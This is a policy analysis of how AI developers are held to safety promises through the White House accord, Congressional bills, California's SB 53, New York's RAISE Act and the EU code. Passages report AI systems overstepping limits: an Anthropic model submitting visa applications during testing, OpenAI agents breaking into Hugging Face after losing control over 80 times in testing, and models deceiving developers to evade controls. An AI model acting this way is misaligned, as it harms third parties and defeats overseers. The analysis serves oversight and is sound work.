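| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | The team's size and powers |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Who qualifies and when the audit must finish |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical controls | How soon the full controls must work |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls in place | What the minimum is |
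| 31 January 2027 | Try to have independent directors meet and judge whether the company is complying | What happens if the committee does not meet |

The companies' promise about the board has the softest wording. They "will aim" to have the committee meet by the end of January, whereas they "committed to" the minimum standards, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post.

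Four weeks is enough time to hire an auditor but not to audit a frontier developer, so a company could meet the December deadline without anyone having examined a model. An auditor hired on 31 December would have a month before the board's review. The standards are due on the same date as the review, so the directors might have to judge compliance with rules that had only just been issued.

Desai found that the accord does not settle who counts as a qualified or independent auditor, and the dates do not change that. They also do not change who sees the audits. The board committee receives them, but the published terms do not require a company to show them to the government, other signatories or the public. A developer could choose to publish its audit, but if it didn't, outsiders would have trouble knowing whether the report was thorough and alarming or superficial.

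Deadlines still help, because journalists can ask on 1 January who each company's auditor is, and a refusal would be informative. The White House could easily add to the pressure by publishing a list of the signatories that had met each deadline, much as the PVC industry's recycling fund named the firms that had paid.

### What the administration has threatened

The accord contains a mild threat, quoted in Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026): "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations." Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported the next day that the administration was considering whether to do this. But the sentence names no date and no failure that would lead to a law. When reporters asked Trump why the companies should be trusted to regulate themselves, he replied, "Because they're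 outstanding people," and firms are likely to take more notice of that answer than of the threat in the accord.

Others in the administration have also played down the prospect of a law. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, announced that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, which Basu took to mean that Sacks considered the job done. The White House had also proposed a national policy framework for AI earlier in the year. It includes innovation without new regulatory bodies and federal rules that override state laws, according to a machine-written summary in *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026), an entry in the AGORA database of AI policy documents.

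The task force has taken a sharper tone. Trump announced it in early October, with Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, as its leader and the vice president and treasury secretary among its members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). A State Department spokesman said that an Anthropic model had submitted visa applications while being tested. In its first action, the task force then told AI companies to report any such behaviour and correct it immediately. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, calls this a rare effort by the administration to exert more power over developers.

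The task force's leaders warned that late reports, inadequate fixes and evasion of responsibility would "not be tolerated". Yet they did not discuss any new laws or rules at their first official meeting, held that same week, according to a White House account cited in Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026). Such a warning is weaker when officials have not said what they would do if it were ignored.

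The meeting did produce two things that might make a later threat more credible. Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, is to build a system for developers to report hacks, breaches and similar problems. The president's science advisers are to write a report on AI risk, covering subjects that include "model control and accountability". Gold (2026) explains in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that adopting the task force's charter started a 120-day period for working out how government should handle AI. That period ends in mid-February 2027, about two weeks after the last of the accord's deadlines, which will give the administration a good opportunity to compare what the companies promised with what they did.

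### What Congress has threatened

On the day of the accord, Senator Mark Warner asked the Senate to pass a bill that would have created an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department. The board would have set enforceable technical standards and security controls. The bill would have required developers to give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release and to report safety incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if there was an imminent threat to national security.

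Warner asked for unanimous consent, which any one senator can block, and Ted Cruz, the Commerce Committee's chair, blocked it. His refusal is weak evidence of how much support the bill had, because senators had barely seen it (it did not yet have a number) and many who favour regulation might reasonably want a committee to look at it first. Cruz objected that the bill gave too much authority to the board and the Commerce Department, and he wanted a role for "independent judges". He also wanted any federal standards to deal with the growing number of state laws.

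Cruz was meanwhile working on a separate bill about catastrophic risks with John Thune, the Republican majority leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. Their bill may have been a more serious threat than Warner's, because the majority leader largely decides which bills reach the Senate floor. Companies might also have welcomed it more, since they could gain from a federal law that replaced stricter state laws. *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) reports that OpenAI was the most supportive of the committee's bipartisan talks.

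Some Republicans wanted more than voluntary promises. On the same day, Josh Hawley called for mandatory testing of models before release. Thom Tillis seemed to prefer a form of certification based on rules the industry considered workable. CBS News reported in *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* that some House Democrats had asked Speaker Mike Johnson to delay the autumn recess until lawmakers passed AI safeguards. Johnson spoke of "steady hands at the wheel" but did not propose a bill.

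By early December there were three major proposals, which Transformer described in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, without overriding stronger state laws.

Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get government approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside companies, make developers liable when their models' unintended actions harm third parties, and let the government require limits on how quickly capabilities grow. That bill was only a discussion draft and had one Republican backer.

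Legislation faces several obstacles that could weaken its threat to developers. Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to start again. Overriding a presidential veto requires a two-thirds vote in each chamber. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after enactment, so even if it were signed in January 2027, it would have little effect before the middle of 2028. A developer that expects several new generations of models by then may discount the threat heavily.

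But the chance of a law could rise quickly. Senator Brian Schatz, who co-sponsored Warner's bill, told reporters that if AI caused a catastrophe before the November election, the Senate should return to Washington to deal with it. Legislators who already have a detailed draft can act soon after an accident. A company deciding whether to neglect its controls has to consider that its neglect could cause such an accident.

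### Companies that ask for a law

Shadow-of-hierarchy theory assumes that firms prefer their own rules to a law. But in September 2026, the chief executives of several leading AI developers were publicly asking for regulation. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) described their warnings as meeting political intransigence in Washington.

When the accord was signed, Amodei stressed that it was only "a start". In a November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he proposed a law requiring risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside companies, and giving the government power to block risky training. He also suggested that a developer might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposed a general pause.

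According to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026), Sacks dismissed this plan as "regulatory capture", in which companies shape regulation to suit themselves. The suspicion is reasonable, because a large developer can bear the cost of assessments and waiting periods more easily than a small one. But a law that suits Anthropic could also protect the public, and a company that worries about a race has an honest reason to want rules that bind its rivals. Whether the suspicion is right depends on the rules themselves. For example, Congress could exempt small developers or refuse to let existing companies choose the evaluators.

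If Amodei means what he writes, threatening Anthropic with this particular law gives it little reason to make concessions. The threat works on companies that dislike the law more than the accord. It could also work on a company that supports regulation in general but fears a specific bill. For example, a company that favours testing might fear compulsory approval. Public statements are a poor guide to which laws a company fears, because it risks little by calling for regulation while Congress is unlikely to pass any.

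### Did the threat produce the accord?

Héritier and Eckert claimed that a threat of legislation makes an industry willing to regulate itself. Events in 2026 fit this claim reasonably well. A series of incidents alarmed the public, members of both parties proposed mandatory rules, and the companies then signed a promise that mentions a possible law.

But other explanations fit too. The incidents embarrassed the companies and gave them a reason to act even if Congress did nothing. The president's invitation was hard to refuse, and his government had many ways to reward or inconvenience a company besides passing an AI safety law. For some signatories, the accord also mostly put existing practices into a shared document. Anthropic's policy already provided for an outside reviewer, and OpenAI had already promised independent evaluators extensive access.

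The accord was also cheap. Suppose that a new team, an auditor and some board meetings cost a developer $20 million a year, and that a strict federal law would cost it $1 billion. Signing would then save money on average if it lowered the chance of that law by more than two percentage points. So the companies' willingness to sign doesn't show that they thought such a law was likely.

The accord may have weakened the threat of legislation. Johnson cited its "robust internal controls and layers of internal and external review" when he resisted calls for regulation. He did so on the day the companies signed it, before any of those layers had a deadline. Roll Call noted that he talked up these principles instead of describing future legislation. When legislators accept a promise in place of a law, companies avoid regulation before they have done what they promised.

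### Is there enough behind it to make companies comply?

Héritier and Eckert also claimed that an industry carries out its promises only if the threat persists, if someone who can impose sanctions monitors it, or if the market rewards it for doing so. Some parts of the accord meet these conditions better than others.

Companies will probably meet the promises that have deadlines, at least formally. Forming a team and hiring an auditor are inexpensive, reporters can check whether a company has done so, and a signatory that broke a promise within three months would embarrass a president who called the accord morally binding.

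The costly promise is to fix what the auditor finds. Suppose that fixing a fault would delay a model at a cost of $500 million, and that the only penalty for releasing it unfixed is a greater chance of the $1 billion law. If outsiders were certain to notice, the chance of the law would have to rise by 50 percentage points to make the delay worthwhile. If they noticed only half the time, the company would merely break even by delaying, even if being noticed raised the chance of the law from zero to certainty. This calculation leaves out lawsuits, resignations and the company's own wish to avoid harming people, which may all matter a good deal. But the threat of legislation alone looks far too weak in December 2026 to make a developer delay an important model.

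Detection is also weak. The audits go to company boards, so the public would mostly depend on journalists and employees, who sometimes reveal failures, but often late. Basu recounts that on the day of the signing, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models started breaking into other organisations' systems. An outside auditor might have heard those warnings in time. Under the accord, however, the auditor would have reported them to OpenAI's board, and only the board could have required the executives to heed them.

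Developers may have commercial reasons for some of the controls. A business that gives an AI agent access to its accounts does not want the agent to break into other people's systems, and it will notice if this happens. Huang told the White House gathering that "safety is how trust is earned", and he may well be right about this kind of failure. Developers preparing to sell shares also need to reassure investors, although Schatz argued that the prospect of enormous share sales would push them to put profit first. Controls against unwanted hacking are therefore somewhat like paper recycling, which firms carried out because it paid.

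Controls against biological and chemical misuse are more like PVC recycling in its early years, because they cost the developer money and most customers would not notice if the developer neglected them.

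## Laws that enforce safety rules companies write themselves

A developer that ignores the White House accord risks embarrassment and perhaps a future law, but California already requires large developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework. The state can fine a company for failing to do any of these, though the company decides which tests its framework contains. New York has passed a similar law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. The EU sets broader duties and lets companies meet them through a code that they helped to write.

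### California's SB 53

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025). The act covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, according to the full text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Its main duties fall on "large" developers, those with revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year.

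A large developer's framework must cover ten subjects, including how the company decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, what safeguards it applies, how it protects unreleased model weights, and how it manages the dangers of using its models internally. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, a foreseeable risk that a model will help to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion of property damage, in one incident. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without human supervision, or escaping control. The law does not specify how dangerous a model may be or how strong the safeguards must be.

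The company must then "implement" and "comply with" its framework. If it makes a material change to the framework, it must publish the change and a justification within 30 days. When it releases a new model, it must publish a report summarising its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. It must not make materially false or misleading statements about these risks or about how well it follows its framework, though the law excuses statements made reasonably and in good faith. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular confidential summaries of the risks from models it uses internally.

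Developers have 15 days from discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law recognises four kinds of incident:

- Someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
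- A model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

SB 53 also bars a company from punishing certain employees for reporting that the company has broken this law or created a substantial danger. The protection covers reports to the attorney general, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague able to deal with the matter. If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

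These protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed who qualified. Other employees must rely on California's general whistleblower law. SB 53 also leaves independent evaluators off the list of people to whom an employee may safely speak, so it would not settle a dispute like the one over Korbak's conversations with METR.

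Only the attorney general can sue for a breach, and the maximum fine is $1 million per violation. That is just under 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as large, and a much smaller share for the leading developers.

### The audits that lawmakers dropped

SB 53 does not require an outside audit. A company's framework must cover its use of third parties, and its report on each new model must disclose how much they were involved, but a company that barely involved them can comply by saying so.

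SB 1047, a stricter California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required a yearly third-party audit from 2026. An earlier draft of SB 53 would also have required yearly audits, but only from 2030, and lawmakers removed the requirement before the final vote. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) describes how the bill was weakened after lobbying by the technology industry.

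New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act changed in much the same way. The earlier version required annual independent audits, according to a summary by LegiPlex. It would also have barred companies from releasing models that posed certain risks, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted after the legislature passed the bill.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 after agreeing on changes with the legislature. In a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". Her complaint is fair, since the law carries large fines, but the amended Act is hardly more specific about what makes a model safe and mostly leaves companies to specify that themselves.

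MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* lists outside audits and whistleblower protection among the provisions dropped from the act. The amendment also cut the maximum fines by 90%, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. A first violation can now cost a company at most $1 million instead of $10 million, and each later one at most $3 million instead of $30 million. Hochul signed the final amendment on 27 March 2026 (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*).

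### New York's RAISE Act as amended

The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), copies much of SB 53, including the $500 million threshold, the ten subjects and the four kinds of incident. Companies must describe "in detail" how they handle each subject, while California requires only a description. They must report an incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California.

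The two laws also count their reporting deadlines from different events. California's 15 days begin when the developer discovers the incident, so a company that monitors its models poorly may report an incident more than 15 days after it happened without breaking that rule. New York's 72 hours begin when the company either determines that an incident has happened or learns enough to reasonably believe so. A company there cannot extend the deadline by delaying its own conclusion, but the 72 hours still do not begin until it has noticed signs of an incident.

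New York is also setting up an office within the Department of Financial Services to administer the law. The office will receive the reports and can write further rules, including new reporting requirements. Large developers must register with it, renew their registration every two years and pay a share of its costs. A large developer that operates in the state without registering can be charged $1,000 a day. Developers cannot legally stop paying the office because they dislike its work, whereas Meta's Oversight Board depends on Meta to renew its funding.

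The office is still very new. Governor Hochul announced its first full-time hire in September (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026), and it opened registration on 10 November (Chip Dispatch, *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal*, 2026). A week later the attorney general, Letitia James, who alone can sue companies for breaking their frameworks, announced a separate AI enforcement unit (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). The Act does not take effect until January, so neither body has yet had a breach to punish.

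### The EU's AI Act and its code of practice

The EU's AI Act puts duties directly on companies that provide general-purpose AI models. Providers of the most capable models must evaluate them, assess and reduce "systemic" risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act states these duties broadly, but the European Commission's code of practice, published on 10 July 2025, turns them into detailed measures, and companies may use it to show that they comply with the Act, as Mondaq explains. The code's safety and security chapter applies only to providers of the most advanced models, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025).

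Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reported 26 early signatories. They included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral and xAI, according to MLex (2025), although xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, and its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, complained of legal uncertainties and measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", as ITPro reported.

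The European Commission promises companies that sign the code less paperwork and more predictability, because it will focus on whether they follow the code. Meta, which did not sign, still has to obey the Act but must show in some other way that it does. This arrangement is better for the public than protecting certified companies from lawsuits, because signatories get an easier way to prove that they obey the law but must still obey all of it.

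The code also goes further than either state on outside checks. Signatories promise to have qualified independent evaluators test their most capable models, as well as testing the models themselves. They can skip the independent testing if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if they searched early and could not find a qualified evaluator. The second exception could matter a good deal while so few organisations can do the work. Signatories still choose their evaluators, with the problems that brings, but they cannot go without one simply because they prefer to.

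The Commission could not enforce these duties for their first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information and documents, access models to evaluate them, and require companies to correct problems or reduce risks. It can also fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026). Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

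### One skipped test under three laws

Suppose a developer with annual revenue of $20 billion has published a safety framework that requires a two-week test of whether each new model could help someone make a biological weapon. A rival is about to launch, and waiting two weeks would cost the developer $40 million in sales. The developer skips the test and releases the model, and nobody has been hurt so far.

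In California, a developer that skips a test required by its own framework has broken the law, but it does not have to report the breach because a skipped test is not a critical safety incident. Its safety staff are the people most likely to know, and the law protects them if they tell the attorney general. An outsider might also notice that the developer's report on the new model does not mention the test. A vague statement that the developer "assessed biological risks" could hide the omission, and if the statement were misleading enough, it would be a second violation.

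The same breach would be about as hard to find in New York. The state's new office could eventually require more detailed reports, but the RAISE Act itself does not protect safety staff.

A signatory to the EU code must also give the Commission a report on its risk assessment when it puts such a model on the market. A specialist there might notice that the test was missing and ask for the results. However, a developer does not violate the AI Act simply by breaking its own framework. The Commission would have to show that the developer had failed in its legal duty to evaluate the model or reduce its risks, and the broken framework would be strong evidence of that.

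| | California | New York, from January 2027 | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely to learn of it | Safety staff and careful readers of the company's reports | The same people | The Commission, if the company signed the code |
| Who can act | Attorney general | Attorney general | Commission |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | $600 million |
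| Share of the company's revenue | 0.005% | 0.005%, then 0.015% | 3% |

If courts counted three violations (the skipped test, a misleading statement about it and an inadequate report), the maximum penalty would be $3 million in California. In New York it would be $7 million if the court treated the second and third as later violations. The two states together could therefore take at most $10 million from a company that had saved $40 million. The company would profit from skipping the test even if both attorneys general were certain to find out and win.

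Under the EU's maximum fine of $600 million, the developer would lose money on average by skipping the test if the chance of being fined exceeded one in fifteen. But the Commission would be unlikely to impose the maximum for one skipped test. If the fine were $60 million, the chance would have to exceed two thirds.

The Commission's power to order corrections may therefore matter more than its fines. The Commission could require the developer to run the test and limit the model's use until the results were in, which would take away much of what the developer had gained by skipping it. Under SB 53, California can fine the developer for missing the test, but the law doesn't provide for an order to carry it out.

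These sums don't include what a company might lose if customers, staff and investors cared that a state had proved the company broke its own safety rules. For a company about to sell shares, that loss could easily exceed $1 million. But companies already faced this reputational pressure before the laws existed, and the laws strengthen the evidence behind it.

### The first real test

In July 2026, six months after SB 53 took effect, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The state concluded that the attack did not meet the law's threshold for reporting (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). This is partly because three of the law's four definitions of a reportable incident require death, injury or a catastrophe, and the fourth requires a model to deceive its own developer in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. New York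 adopted the same definitions, so its shorter reporting deadline would not have helped.

This gap is serious because an overseer can learn from near misses before a disaster, as American aviation did. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both California bills, told Pho that Newsom should have accepted the stricter SB 1047.

California Attorney General Rob Bonta nevertheless opened a formal investigation into OpenAI in August and served the company with a subpoena on 29 September, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued OpenAI on 15 November. His office's announcement of the lawsuit, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), accuses the company of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring.

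The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs of trouble in the weeks before the attack, and only learned of the attack when Hugging Face told the company days later. OpenAI had admitted to the Attorney General's office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. But it allegedly answered subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. No court has yet ruled on these claims.

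One allegation is that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies". The complaint's title page cites California's older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, although SB 53 seems to have been written to punish this kind of breach. OpenAI's internal policies may have contained promises that its published framework did not. The older laws may also be more useful, since Bonta is asking the court to order changes at the company as well as impose penalties.

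Bonta sued about four months after the attack, whereas the Federal Trade Commission went six years without charging Facebook under its 2012 order. But California investigated after a victim had discovered the attack and the public had heard about it. The case is good evidence that a state will respond to a publicly known incident, but it provides little evidence about whether the state would ever find a test that a company had quietly skipped. The dispute over the subpoenas also suggests that an investigation is much harder when the state has no inspector or auditor who already knows what happened.

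### Overriding and delaying the rules

California's fine is so small that developers may worry more about what the state could pass next. Suppose that being caught skipping the test would raise the chance of a stricter California law by 10 percentage points, and that this law would cost the hypothetical developer $500 million. The expected cost is $50 million, more than the $40 million the developer would save by skipping the test. Congress can weaken this threat just by seeming likely to override state laws. If the developer thinks there is an even chance that Congress will do so first, the expected cost falls to $25 million, and skipping the test is profitable again.

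CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* says the federal government has "actively opposed" the states' attempts to regulate frontier AI. A 2025 budget bill included a proposed ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove it. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court.

The latest proposal is a bipartisan draft called the Great American AI Act. It would set up a federal framework and, for three years, override state and local laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). Nobody had formally introduced it by early December. A lawsuit like Bonta's might survive the act because it relies on general laws, but SB 53 and the RAISE Act would be much more exposed.

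Federal law could also replace the state rules with stronger ones, as some bills before Congress would. Developers reasonably object to following different rules in each state, but so far this objection is weak for safety frameworks, because New York deliberately aligned its law with California's. Both states can also let a company satisfy their incident-reporting rules by following an equivalent federal standard, and punish it if it doesn't follow that standard. This avoids duplicate paperwork while preserving the states' power to act.

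The EU has weakened its threat mainly by delaying rules. Its rules on high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, were due to apply from August 2026. Amendments known as the AI Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

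Despite the amendments, the Commission's powers over general-purpose models began on time, so the delay does not directly excuse frontier developers from any obligation. But it gives them a reason to think that the EU may postpone deadlines if enough companies say they are not ready, and developers of older models might hope the EU will postpone their August 2027 deadline.

### Would companies write modest rules?

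The best argument for these laws is that governments don't yet know enough to write detailed safety rules themselves. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify*, whose authors include Ziosi (2026), points out that a government that regulates too early may lock in useless rules, while one that waits may leave the public exposed. SB 53 lets the companies, which have most of the expertise, design their own precautions, and makes them disclose evidence that lawmakers can use later. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) similarly calls compulsory transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. Several contributors to the Carnegie report have since moved to Anthropic, OpenAI or the California office that receives the incident reports, so they know the subject well but are not all independent observers.

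The argument is strong on trust but weaker on verification. California can read what companies send it and investigate suspected breaches, but SB 53 gives it no right to enter a company or test a model. Ziosi et al. accept that the state needs to get better at evaluating models and make sure it hears about serious incidents.

One objection to these laws is that a company that can be fined for breaking its own rules will write rules that are hard to break. An attorney general could more easily prove a violation of "We will test every new model for two weeks" than of "We will assess biological risks as appropriate." The economists' models predict this behavior, and Google did much the same before the EU's disinformation code gained legal force.

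The hypothetical developer could also have deleted the test from its framework instead of skipping it. California gives developers 30 days to publish a change, so the public might have learned of the deletion only after the model's release. However, a court might hold the company to the version that was public at the time. The company would have to publish a justification for the change, but the law does not require that the justification be a good one.

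SB 53 had been in force for nearly two months when Anthropic dropped its pledge to stop training models it could not be sure were safe. The law did not prevent this, and Anthropic handles its legal duties in separate documents from its voluntary policy. Any company can keep its ambitious promises in one document and its enforceable ones in another. It cannot lie freely in the voluntary document, because SB 53 also forbids misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk, but it can still change what it promises there.

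It is hard to tell how much the laws have lowered companies' ambitions. Brookings observes that much of SB 53 writes into law what the major companies already claimed to do. That changes little for the leaders, but it matters for a laggard, which must now publish a framework and can't quietly abandon it. Brookings also expects safety reports to become normal in procurement and fundraising. If customers and investors start comparing frameworks, a company with a very thin one could lose business.

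New York requires detail, which should make vague frameworks a little riskier, especially if its new office writes rules about what counts as detail. The EU offers better protection because its duties to evaluate models and reduce risks apply whatever a company has promised. A developer there that deleted the test would still have to convince the Commission that it had evaluated the model properly. The drawback is that the Commission needs enough experts to challenge the developer's judgment.

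California's lawmakers have begun to revise their approach, introducing several bills on frontier AI on 7 December 2026, the first day of the new session. One would place independent safety auditors inside the companies, according to PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026). In *RTFB*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads two of the others closely and thinks AB 1 would bring SB 53 closer to what it should have been. The other, SB 27, would go much further by setting minimum spending on safety, limiting the computing power companies may use for AI research, delaying the use of new models in that research and potentially letting the government cap how fast capabilities grow.

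An auditor inside the hypothetical developer would probably have noticed the skipped test within days. But if the developer had never put the test in its framework, the auditor would have had no breach to report unless the law also set a minimum standard for testing.
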